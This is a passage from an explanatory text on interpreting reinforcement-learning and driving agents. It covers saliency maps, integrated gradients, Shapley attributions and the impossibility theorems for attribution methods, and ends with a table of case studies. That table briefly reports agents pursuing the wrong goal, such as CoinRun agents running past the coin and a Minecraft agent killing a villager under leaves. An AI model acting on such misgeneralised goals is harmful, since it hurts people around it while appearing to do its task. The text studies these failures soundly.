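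Shapley values don't depend on units either. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) applies them to an agent's expected return when it knows only some of its inputs, such as the direction of a goal but not its distance. Suppose the return is 6 with both inputs, 4 with direction alone and 0 otherwise. Direction adds 4 if the agent learns it first and 6 if it learns it second, so its share is the average, 5, and distance gets the remaining 1. The difficulty is that someone has to decide how the agent acts when an input is missing.

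### A car with seven cameras

In *TuringPAI* (2026), the car maker XPeng describes a driving model that takes four consecutive frames from seven cameras and plans the car's path for the next six seconds. The model learned from about 298,000 hours of recorded driving, and the report describes no reinforcement learning. We can still ask what a highlighted object contributes to the model's decisions, as we can for a reinforcement-learning agent.

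XPeng compressed the visual information that reaches the planning part of the model, and used integrated gradients to check whether the important cues remained. In a daytime left turn, the maps for both the compressed and uncompressed versions highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. In a left turn at night, both highlighted the traffic signal and parts of the vehicle in front. XPeng calls the analysis qualitative and shows seven scenes. It does not report covering a highlighted object and measuring how the planned path changed.

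This study uses saliency maps more modestly than the air-traffic study does, and it also measures the compressed model's performance. The model's average errors in predicting the path stayed within 1.2% of the original's, and the share of frames that a collision detector flagged rose only from 0.258% to 0.263%. The evidence that compression did little damage comes from these measurements rather than from the maps.

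The night scene shows why the maps add less information. In recorded traffic, the car in front usually stops when the light turns red, so bright patches on both the signal and the taillights don't show which the model would follow if only one of them indicated a stop. XPeng also notes weaker responses in the darker surroundings. The report does not specify the baseline, but if it was black, a pedestrian in dark clothes could strongly affect the model's decision and hardly appear on the map.

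### How much of the gradient falls on the pear?

Similar robot models receive camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a pear in a bowl. They too learn largely from recordings, here of robots carrying out tasks. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how strongly such a model's actions depend on the object it is supposed to handle.

They first covered the object with the picture's average colour and measured how much the model's internal state changed. In the model π0.5, the effect grew through the early and middle layers, then faded in the last ones. STAR tries to counteract this fading without retraining the model. Each layer normally adds an update to the internal state, but in the last third of the layers STAR adds a running average of the updates instead, so that information from earlier layers carries through.

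To see what this did, they computed the gradient of the robot's action for every pixel and took the share that fell on the object:

share = (sum of gradient sizes on the object) / (sum over the whole image).

The share rose on all five sets of tasks in a simulated benchmark. Measuring this share is a better use of a gradient map than colouring a few frames, because it can be compared across many scenes. However, the gradient measures only changes along the direction in which the robot is already moving, so a pixel that would turn the arm sideways without speeding it up or slowing it down scores zero.

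Zhao and colleagues also repeated the masking test, using scattered pixels and a patch of background, each about the same size as the object, as controls. With STAR, covering the object changed the internal state in a late layer by 8.7% of the state's size, compared with 5.6% without it. Covering the controls had a smaller effect, but the published ratios imply that this effect also rose, from about 3.1% to 4.4%. Much of the increase therefore came from greater sensitivity to any missing pixels. The test also did not measure whether the robot's action changed.

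The attention maps hardly changed, so someone who had looked only at those would have concluded that STAR did nothing.

The gradient share predicted success poorly. It rose on all five sets of tasks, but π0.5 did clearly better on only one, where the goal or the target object had changed (18.8% success, up from 6.8%). On three others its success rate fell slightly, which could easily be chance. Across all the models and benchmarks, STAR raised the success rate by an average of 4 percentage points. In a test with a physical robot and a real pear, the model succeeded 19 times out of 40 with STAR and 17 without, which is no evidence of a difference.

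### Training an agent on its own map

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, used the map to change the agent. They trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning in front of a fixed background, then tested them with videos playing behind them. Ordinary agents cope badly with this. The new method, SGQN, adds two tasks to training:

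1. It computes a saliency map of the Q-value, keeps the brightest pixels and blacks out the rest. The network is penalised by (Q(s, a) − Q(s with the rest blacked out, a))², so it learns to give the same Q-value without the dark pixels.
2. The network has to predict which pixels were bright from a version of the frame blended with an unrelated photograph. This encourages it to keep track of them when the background changes.

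In the hardest test, which also replaced the ground and the shadows, SGQN scored 748 on average, 60% more than the best earlier method. The basic algorithm scored 126. Adding only the first task raised its score to 362, and adding only the second raised it to 375, so both tasks contribute.

The maps may still have been wrong about what mattered to the agent, because they came from Guided Backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test on photographs. If the method behaved the same way here, it would mostly have traced outlines. The robot's body has clear outlines, and learning to rely on the body would help an agent ignore a background video, whatever it had relied on before.

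A correct map could even make training worse. Suppose an agent judges the robot's position partly from its shadow. A correct map highlights the shadow, and SGQN then trains the agent to keep relying on it. If the map wrongly left the shadow out, the trained agent would do better when the shadow disappears. The gain in score shows that the masks helped training, but not that they described the agent correctly. Showing that would require at least comparing them with masks from another source, such as an object detector or an untrained network.

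Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the first maps are "reasonably good", and that their idea of a good policy is "strongly grounded in an anthropomorphic point of view". The first task makes the maps more accurate in one respect by changing the network, which learns not to depend on the dark pixels. The maps still don't explain how the agent uses the bright ones.

### Masks, tokens and a small robot car

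Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, training agents on recorded exploration before anyone has chosen a task. Their method hides the pixels with the smallest gradients and has the network predict, from the rest, which action the agent took and what happened next. It beat the best earlier method by 13% to 33% in three of four groups of simulated tasks and roughly matched it in the fourth.

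They also varied the weight of the masked predictions for a walking robot, while keeping the same predictions from full frames. The average score was 341 without the masked predictions, 439 at the best weight and 396 when the weight was too high. This isolates the benefit of the masks fairly well, but it doesn't show how much of that benefit comes from hiding these particular pixels and how much from practising on incomplete pictures.

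*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) applies the same approach to text, using reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics problems. Such training normally gives every word of a solution the same credit or blame for the final answer. GRAIL gives more to the words with the largest gradients for that answer, which raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points across five models. But it gave the most weight to words at the beginning and end of the reasoning, and Pala and colleagues explain that words there accumulate a high gradient "regardless of their semantic content".

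GRAIL worked best when it reweighted only the wrong solutions. For one model, this raised accuracy from 55.2% to 58.9%, while reweighting only the correct solutions lowered it to 53.3%. A map that reliably picked out the steps that produced an answer should help with correct solutions too. Pala and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the map is better at locating errors than at finding the decisive correct steps. They also warn that it misses words that matter only in combination.

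The largest gains come from a small robot car. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it entirely in simulation, where the colours and lighting differ from those of a real track. They first trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning with randomly varied scenery, and computed which pixels contributed to its wheel commands. They then trained a second agent, the student, on altered pictures:

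new picture = I + (1 − A) × (F − I)

Here I is the original picture, F is a version with different textures and lighting but the same shapes, and A is the teacher's attribution, from 0 to 1. A pixel with an attribution of 0.9 gets a tenth of the alteration. On two real tracks without obstacles, the student travelled an average distance of 9.95, compared with 3.49 for the teacher and 1.07 for an agent without varied scenery.

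The improvement is too large and consistent to be luck during the test drives, although it seems to come from one trained copy of each agent. How much the map contributed is unknown, because the student also had extra training terms that kept its actions and its own map close to the teacher's, and Yao and colleagues compare only the three complete agents. The natural comparison would be a student trained with the same alteration spread evenly over the picture. The map was meant to describe the teacher, which drove about a third as far as the student, so the student's success is little evidence of whether the map described the teacher correctly.

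Yao and colleagues then use the student's maps, which are concentrated on the lane markings and obstacles, to help explain its success. They caution that a plausible map doesn't guarantee good control. Another reason for caution is that training penalised the student for attribution outside the teacher's bright regions, so it was trained partly to produce tidy maps.

Saliency-R1, a 2026 method by Gong and colleagues, trains models that answer questions about pictures. According to *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026), it rewards the model for the fraction of its saliency map that falls inside a box marked in advance. A model trained this way should have a bright map inside the box, but its answer may not depend on what the box contains. One could begin to test this by covering the box and asking the question again.

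## What the cases share: limits that follow from the mathematics

In Pong and CoinRun, even a perfectly accurate map would not have shown how the agent would act in an unfamiliar situation. Agents can have the same map in a familiar situation but act differently in an unfamiliar one, as when they divide credit differently between CoinRun's coin and wall. Two short formulas show how general the problem is.

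### Two functions with one map

Suppose two cues, x1 and x2, each range from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). One network computes x1 · x2 and another computes x1 + x2 − 1.

| Measured at x1 = x2 = 1 | x1 · x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for each input | 1 | 1 |
| Change in output if either input alone goes to 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Output if both inputs go to 0 | 0 | −1 |
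| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 each | 1 each |

Now suppose each agent acts whenever its output is above −0.5. The product agent's output never falls below 0, so it always acts, and the cues have no effect on its behaviour. The sum agent doesn't act when both cues are absent. Yet gradient maps and removal maps made with both cues present are identical for the two agents, and they highlight both cues.

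The difference between the two functions is (1 − x1)(1 − x2), which is 0 whenever either cue is fully present. A method that starts from this frame and changes one cue at a time, by any amount, will therefore get exactly the same readings from both functions, however careful the measurement. An experimenter has to change both cues at once to tell the functions apart.

Integrated gradients separates the two functions because its path from (0, 0) changes both cues at once. But it gives the product the same shares as min(1, x1 + x2), so it fails to separate that pair.

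The gap grows quickly with more cues. Ten cues that are either present or absent can occur in 1,024 combinations. A removal map uses the network's output for only 11 of them: the full frame and the ten frames with one cue missing. The other 1,013 outputs could take any value without changing the map. LIME, RISE and Shapley values use more combinations, but they still reduce the results to ten numbers, which many different functions can share.

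In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues criticize perturbation maps for missing such joint effects. Their method, VisionMask, trains a second network to draw a mask for each action. The visible part of the frame should lead the agent to that action, and the hidden part alone should leave it with no preference. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask scored 95.9% for accuracy, one of their three measures of faithfulness, while the blur method and SARFA each scored 16.9%. Some of this advantage comes from training VisionMask on a goal much like the one the measures test. A mask shows only which regions together are enough for the action. For both functions above, a mask that keeps the output at 1 has to include both cues, so it can't show which function the network computes.

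### What the impossibility theorems say

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit for a whole class of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. These methods have two properties:

- They are *complete*: the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- They are *linear*: if the network simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

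Someone wants to know how the output responds, for example whether it rises or falls, when one input changes within a certain range around its present value. The theorem needs two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously, and the baseline must give some weight to values outside that range. Second, the possible networks must be varied enough to combine either response inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

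A one-input example shows why the attribution can't determine how the output responds to a small change in the input. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. One network outputs x. Another outputs 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x from there on. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both cases. But if x rises to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.9. The general proof works the same way. For any attribution and any local response, one can change the function outside the local range to produce that attribution while keeping that response.

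"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Take any rule that looks only at the attribution and answers "rising" or "falling", possibly with some randomness. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising networks, and q the lowest over all the falling ones. The theorem says that

p + q ≤ 1.

A coin flip that ignores the network achieves p + q = 1, so no rule can guarantee more than that. This limit applies to the worst case. Trained networks may be much better behaved than the ones in the proof, so people who read these maps aren't necessarily wrong half the time.

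Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider averages. Suppose a network computes ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the input is 1 and the baseline is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction about 31% of the time. Their general result puts this error rate between 25% and 50%, but the printed statement seems to omit the condition that the baseline averages 0. With the baseline fixed at 0.87, which the printed conditions allow, the error rate is only about 1%.

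They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to chance, but each feature was a single pixel. People read saliency maps by looking at whole objects, so the image results are weaker evidence about maps of agents than the theorem, which extends to groups of features.

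The theorem limits what one can infer from attribution methods that meet two requirements. That is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description, which is that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, the blur method or SARFA, because they aren't complete, though the two-function example shows how gradients and single removals fail.

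There are several ways around the theorem:

- If the network is linear, the attributions do give the right answer.
- If the question concerns a small enough change, the plain gradient answers it reliably.
- One can put the question to the network directly, by changing the input and recording the output.

Testing a network's behavior directly can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that might contain a watermark, and a network whose output can't change faster than its input. Detecting an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change in the pixels, with over 90% reliability, takes about 20,000 runs of the network. By their formula, one pixel would take five runs. Ten pixels take so many more because the search has to cover joint changes without knowing which ones matter. Stopping the opponent in Pong or moving the coin in CoinRun takes far fewer runs because the experimenter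 already knows which change to test.

### When cues go together

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a related proof, checked with the proof assistant Lean, for strongly correlated inputs. It shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when equally good models rely on the features differently. "Complete" here means that the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair, not that the scores add up to a particular total.

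In the simple Pong rule, a faithful ranking puts the ball first for an agent that gives the ball a weight of 0.8, and the opponent's paddle first for an agent that gives the ball 0.3. A single ranking for both agents must be wrong about one of them or leave the two objects unranked. A correct map of one trained agent may therefore be a poor guide to another agent from the same training program.

### Shapley values for actions, predictions and outcomes

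Some of the confusion in the earlier cases came from explaining the wrong quantity, which a better definition can fix. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) illustrates this with a small grid in which moving north is the best action everywhere. The agent's estimated return from moving north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. If the agent's position is unknown, the best guess is 8.5. Learning that it is in the lower row reduces the guess to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. That correctly explains the estimate, but the coordinate doesn't affect what the agent does or how well it performs. The coin's positive score in CoinRun raised the same problem.

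The 2025 extension, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, defines three separate attributions. Each uses the standard Shapley formula:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(C and i) − v(C)]

Here C is the set of features revealed before feature i, and v(C) is the result when only those features are known. The three attributions differ in what v measures:

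- For *behaviour*, v is the probability of the chosen action, averaged over the states the agent visits that match the known features.
- For *prediction*, v is the estimated return, averaged in the same way.
- For *outcome*, v is the return the agent would actually get if it acted on the known features alone in this state and normally everywhere else.

The paper illustrates the difference with a vehicle that reads road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but the route to the left is equally short. At the second, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles, and turning right would take the vehicle off the map. The vehicle loses 1 point per move and earns 10 for arriving, so the returns are 8 and 9. The sign's direction and distance have equal Shapley values throughout, and the table shows the value for each.

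| What the attribution explains | First junction | Second junction | What it takes to compute exactly, with n features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 | An average over states for each of the 2ⁿ sets of features |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 | The same number of averages |
| Outcome: return achieved | 0 | +2.5 | The behaviour averages, plus a new estimate of the return for each set |

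At the first junction, the same sign makes the right turn more likely and lowers the predicted return, but does not change the return achieved. A single heatmap of "importance" would not separate these three effects.

A blank prediction map can be just as misleading. In Tic-Tac-Toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is 0 on every board and every square gets a prediction score of 0. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent will lose unless it blocks, and the outcome scores are highest for the two squares the opponent holds.

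These attributions still don't separate correlated cues. The direction and distance get equal credit because either is enough to identify the junction, and they would get equal credit even if the vehicle's network used only the direction. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle would each get half the credit for the agent's target height, whatever weights the network gave them.

Another version fills in each unknown feature independently of the known ones. For the simple Pong rule, this would give the ball and paddle credit in proportion to their weights, so it could tell the agents apart. But it runs the network on frames in which the ball and paddle are far apart, which normal play hardly ever produces. The 2025 paper argues for averaging over states that really occur, because an agent's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two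 versions agree only when the features are independent. Someone worried about a shortcut would probably want the version with the unusual frames, since a shortcut causes trouble precisely when the correlation breaks.

### The cost, and what remains open

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. A 4-by-4 version of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is close to the limit of exact calculation. Explaining outcomes in all of those states would require about 11 billion separate estimates of the return. An Atari agent's input is far larger, with 28,224 brightness values.

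In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train networks to estimate these values instead. One network learns what the agent would do with some features hidden, and another uses its outputs to learn the Shapley values. Explaining outcomes requires another network that estimates the return for any state and any set of known features. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features, the average squared errors fell below 0.01. Replacing the first network with single random samples halved the total training time.

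Beechey and Şimşek then tested larger problems, with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, though only for explanations of behaviour. Training settled after about 1.9 million updates, but nobody can compute the exact values at that size to check the result. A low training error shows only that the second network's explanations fit the first network's approximations. They also say that studies with users are still needed.

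The 2025 paper states that even exact values don't reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. It also corrects a mistake in the 2023 paper, which swapped the contributions of a taxi's x and y coordinates and then interpreted the swapped values. People can evidently read a plausible story into a mathematically sound attribution as easily as into a heatmap.

One also can't find an agent's goal simply by adding up these attributions. Each feature's behaviour score averages exactly 0 over all the states the agent visits, because the scores measure departures from the agent's average behaviour over those same states. Outcome scores don't cancel in this way, but the paper doesn't establish what their average would mean.

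### ReShap: a readable copy of the agent

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) combines Shapley values with a simpler model that imitates the agent. For Atari games, a neural network reduces the screen to 16 numbers. The program records the agent's actions over 1,000 episodes, computes Shapley values for the 16 numbers, and fits a decision tree and two kinds of regression to the recorded actions. The fitting does not use the Shapley values, so the tree's success does not show whether they are right.

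A tree does show how inputs combine, which a saliency map can't. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. One path through the tree amounts to "if the lander is descending fast enough and its rate of rotation is below a threshold, fire the main engine". In Ms. Pac-Man, one path tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features have no stated meaning, so the rule is readable but isn't expressed in terms of ghosts or pellets.

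The trees earned nearly the same return as the DQN and PPO agents in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. (The A2C agents in both games took the same action at every step, so copying them was trivial.) In LunarLander, however, a tree that matched the DQN agent's action in 78.0% of states earned only 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression matched 73.0% of the actions and earned 198.4% of the return. Neither is a close copy, since a model that nearly doubles the agent's return must also act differently in situations that matter. The printed trees are cut to three levels, but the results come from the full trees.

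In a study, fifty people worked out the tree's action for four Ms. Pac-Man states. The questions gave values such as 15,111.683 for features 2, 4 and 12, which don't seem to belong to the tree the paper describes. In any case, following a tree correctly shows that people can read its rules, but it doesn't show that the agent's network uses them.

Like the saliency map, the tree can't show which of two cues the agent uses when they always occur together, because it learns only from states that the agent visited. If the ball and the opponent's paddle are always level, a tree that tests either one will match the recorded actions equally well. A tree fitted to ordinary CoinRun levels could likewise include the coin or leave it out. Plans and memory are even harder to capture, because a tree that receives only the current features has no access to what the agent stored earlier.

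### The cases side by side

In the table, "missing" means the part of the decision that the highlighted regions could not show. The table includes Sokoban, although Bush and colleagues drew no saliency map, because their edits show what one would have left out.

| Case | What was highlighted | What was inferred | What test was made | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, the "kill shot" | The agent's own paddle, hardly the ball | The agent had memorised a winning series of moves | None | Memory: the agent may have tracked the ball in earlier frames |
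| Breakout | The site of the future tunnel | The agent aims at tunnels | Mirroring the wall; the bright patch did not follow the tunnel | Goal: whether the agent steers the ball there |
| Amidar | The displayed score | The agent uses the score as a guide to the board | Changing the display; reward fell but saliency hardly changed | Combination: how the number affects the choice of move |
| Chess, the queen sacrifice | The queen, rook and bishop | These pieces make the move work | Comparison with experts' marks on other puzzles; no test of the engine's search | Plan: the order of the moves and the squares involved |
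| Pong, the opponent's paddle | The ball and both paddles | The agent returns the ball by tracking it | Stopping the opponent; most agents lost badly | Correlated cues: whether the agent needs the ball or the paddle |
| CoinRun | The coin, as good news for the critic | The agent pursues the coin, as a reader might conclude | Moving the coin; the agents generally ran past it | Goal: the coin or the end of the level |
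| Sokoban | No map; probes found planned routes | The agent acts on a plan | Editing the plan; the agent often pushed the box along the new route | Plan and memory: two different routes from the same board |
| Minecraft | Leaves more than trunks, from a distance | The agent recognises trees by superficial cues | Putting a villager under the leaves; the agent killed it in about 30% of episodes | Combination: which cues together count as a tree |
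| Air traffic control | The coordinates of the no-fly zone | The agent had become more aware of the danger | None | Correlated cues: the zone was always in the middle of the map |
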